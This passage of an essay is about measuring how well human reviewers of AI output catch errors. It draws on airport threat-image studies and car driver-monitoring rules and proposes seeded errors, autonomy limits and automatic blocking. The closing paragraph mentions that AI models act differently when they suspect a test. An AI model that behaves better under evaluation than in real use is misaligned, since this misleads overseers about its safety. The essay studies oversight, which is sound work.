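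The best evidence on whether the scores mean anything comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analyzed 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. To find out, they split each screener's results randomly into halves and compared the two scores. From this they calculated reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that comes from real differences and not from luck. It rises with the number of images according to a standard formula:

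*r*₂ = *k* × *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ is the reliability of the original test and *r*₂ is the reliability of a test *k* times as long. If a 100-image test has a reliability of 0.7, a 200-image test has a reliability of 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82, and a 400-image test about 0.90. Testing specialists accept 0.7 for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when the score has consequences for the person tested.

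In the first half-year, test scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after 93 images per screener. In the last half-year, that took 189 images, and a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728, more than any screener saw. The test had become too easy. Average scores had risen, so screeners bunched near the top and chance had more effect on their ranking. The screeners may have become better at their work or learned to recognize the images.

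Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding an item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in a screener's score on the projected images. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener will find 90% of real weapons.

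The airport data show that planted items can measure performance, but not whether planting them makes screeners better at finding real weapons, because every screener in the data saw the planted items.

### What a reviewer's score is worth

Most people who review AI output would see far fewer test cases than a screener, who got an average of 345 in half a year. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, or 70%, the result is compatible with any true rate from about 46% to 88%. Someone at the low end of that range would catch 14 or more about once in 40 such tests, and someone at the high end would catch 14 or fewer about as often.

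A camera detects a driver's lapse in seconds, but measuring how well a reviewer catches errors takes weeks or months. A reviewer who reads 50 files a day, with errors planted in 2.9% of them (the rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied), needs about 14 working days to meet 20 planted errors. Catching 140 of 200 would narrow the estimate of the reviewer's catch rate to roughly 63% to 76%, but meeting 200 errors would take more than half a year.

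A quick verdict on one reviewer would often be wrong. If an employer retrained anyone who caught fewer than 10 of 20 seeded errors, a reviewer whose true catch rate had dropped from 70% to 50% would fall below that line only about 41% of the time. Fifty reviewers with 20 test cases each produce 1,000 results, enough to measure the average catch rate to within about 3 percentage points. Seeded errors are therefore better suited to judging a team, an interface or a workload than to judging an employee, at least in the first months.

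The test also needs genuine items known to be correct. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms, because the airport's system did not separate them from bags rejected for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid.

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to adopt seeded testing. They also cite a precedent from medicine, the requirement that US clinical laboratories process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. They report that companies have tested their AI monitors with planted failures, but that nobody has published such a test of the staff who review what those monitors flag.

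Planting errors is riskier in some jobs than in others. A fake tumor in a hospital's queue could delay a real patient's care, and the system would have to reveal it at once, as airports do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies, instead of planting errors, record every defect in AI-generated work and note whether people found it during review, after review or only once the work was in use. But this method counts only errors that eventually come to light, and a wrongly refused loan may never be discovered.

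### Translating the rules

Most of the car rules have a workable counterpart in AI oversight if there is a way to measure the overseer. The counterparts below are inferences from the car rules, though several resemble proposals by Mitchell and colleagues.

| Rule for cars | Counterpart for AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Monitor the driver | Record review time and evidence opened, and check both against seeded errors |
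| Add up short looks away | Keep a running count of rushed approvals and missed test cases |
| Brake earlier for a distracted driver | Block more actions, or make them reversible, when checking gets worse |
| Stop the car if the driver does not respond | Pause the agent at a safe point when nobody answers |
| Give no credit for assistance beyond engagement | Limit what the AI may do to what people have shown they can check |

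Counting accumulated lapses matters for anyone who approves a long series of small actions. A 60-word prompt takes about 15 seconds to read, so an approval after two seconds is rushed. One rushed approval proves little, but ten in the last 30 would be a reasonable trigger. The count should cover only prompts with real consequences, much as Euro NCAP treats a look at the mirror differently from a look at the glovebox. One slow, careful approval should not reset the count. Ford's timer restarted after the driver looked ahead for a fifth of a second, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study seem to have lost their extra caution after a single task that went well.

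Making the system more cautious is probably the easiest rule to carry over, because the inattentive person doesn't have to do anything. When a reviewer's approvals speed up, the agent could work on a copy of the files, or a stricter classifier could decide which commands to block. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than its testers did, so most of the protection against errors of that kind would come from the automatic backup anyway. A false alarm causes some delay, but it adds to the reviewer's work only if the reviewer has to resolve it.

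AI oversight needs one precaution that cars do not, because developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and training then produces more output that is easy to approve without checking. Developers could break the loop by not training on approvals given during a lapse in attention.

Suspending the system when nobody is watching is technically simple for an agent that already waits for permission, but the delays will tempt companies to remove the human. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. In medicine, locking a tired radiologist out of an AI tool could harm the patients the rule is meant to protect. The radiologist could still read the scan, but readers in the brain study found fewer aneurysms without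 the AI. A break or a change of task would be a better response.

Euro NCAP's balance principle translates into a limit on an AI agent's autonomy. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 of an agent's actions are harmful, and that the employer will tolerate 3 uncaught harmful actions a week. If reviewers catch 70%, 0.6 get through per 1,000 actions, and the agent may take 5,000 actions a week. But if the 70% comes from the reviewer who caught 14 of 20, the true catch rate may be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would put the limit between about 2,800 and 12,500 actions. A cautious employer would start at the low end and raise the limit as results came in. It would also have to measure the catch rate again after each increase, since more actions per reviewer may lower it.

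*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. The paper also describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target. An employer therefore can't tell from an agent's accuracy alone how much checking it needs.

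Ljung Aust and other safety experts told the Financial Times columnist that drivers should stay involved in the steering while the automation helps in the background. This is some of the best advice for cars, and it doesn't require detecting lapses. The nearest equivalent in review work is for people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend because it keeps the AI's answer from anchoring theirs. A doctor, for example, would mark a scan before looking at the software's marks. This loses much of the time the AI would save, and people may dislike it, as drivers might dislike being asked to steer.

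### Gaming, surveillance and staged tests

When a measure has consequences, people find ways to satisfy it without paying attention. Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel, and reviewers who know that software is timing them can leave the window open and do something else. Seeded errors resist this better, since the obvious way to score well is to look for errors, but they fail when reviewers can recognize the fakes. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. They also note that when the system indicates that a suspicious item was not a projection, or shows the bag again without the fake, the screener may assume too quickly that the rest of the bag is safe. Airports use covert tests with real objects partly for this reason. An employer could draw its test cases from mistakes the AI has made and retire each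 one after a few uses.

Worker surveillance is a harder problem because an employee has more to lose than the driver of a private car. EU law requires a car's warning system to delete its data immediately, and the system can do no more to the driver than sound a chime. An employer who records how long each person spends on each file can use the record to set pay or choose whom to dismiss. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are a form of workplace surveillance and leave open how to weigh the trade-off. The concern is realistic, since some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores on projected images.

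The car rules suggest a partial answer. Software could use momentary signals, such as review time, to slow the agent down and then discard them. It could report catch rates to managers only for whole teams. Individual results would lead to a break or more training, since a score based on 20 test cases is too imprecise to justify a penalty. The drawback is that after a disaster, nobody could reconstruct what the reviewer had looked at, a problem European crash investigators also face. An employer that wants to keep the data for other purposes will have little reason to accept these limits unless the law imposes them.

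People behave differently when they suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted flaws to overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work. Unlike lane-centering systems, AI models also change their behavior when they suspect a test. An agent's error rate may therefore be lower in a staged evaluation than in real use, and a limit on its autonomy based on that rate could then be too permissive even if every reviewer were fully attentive.
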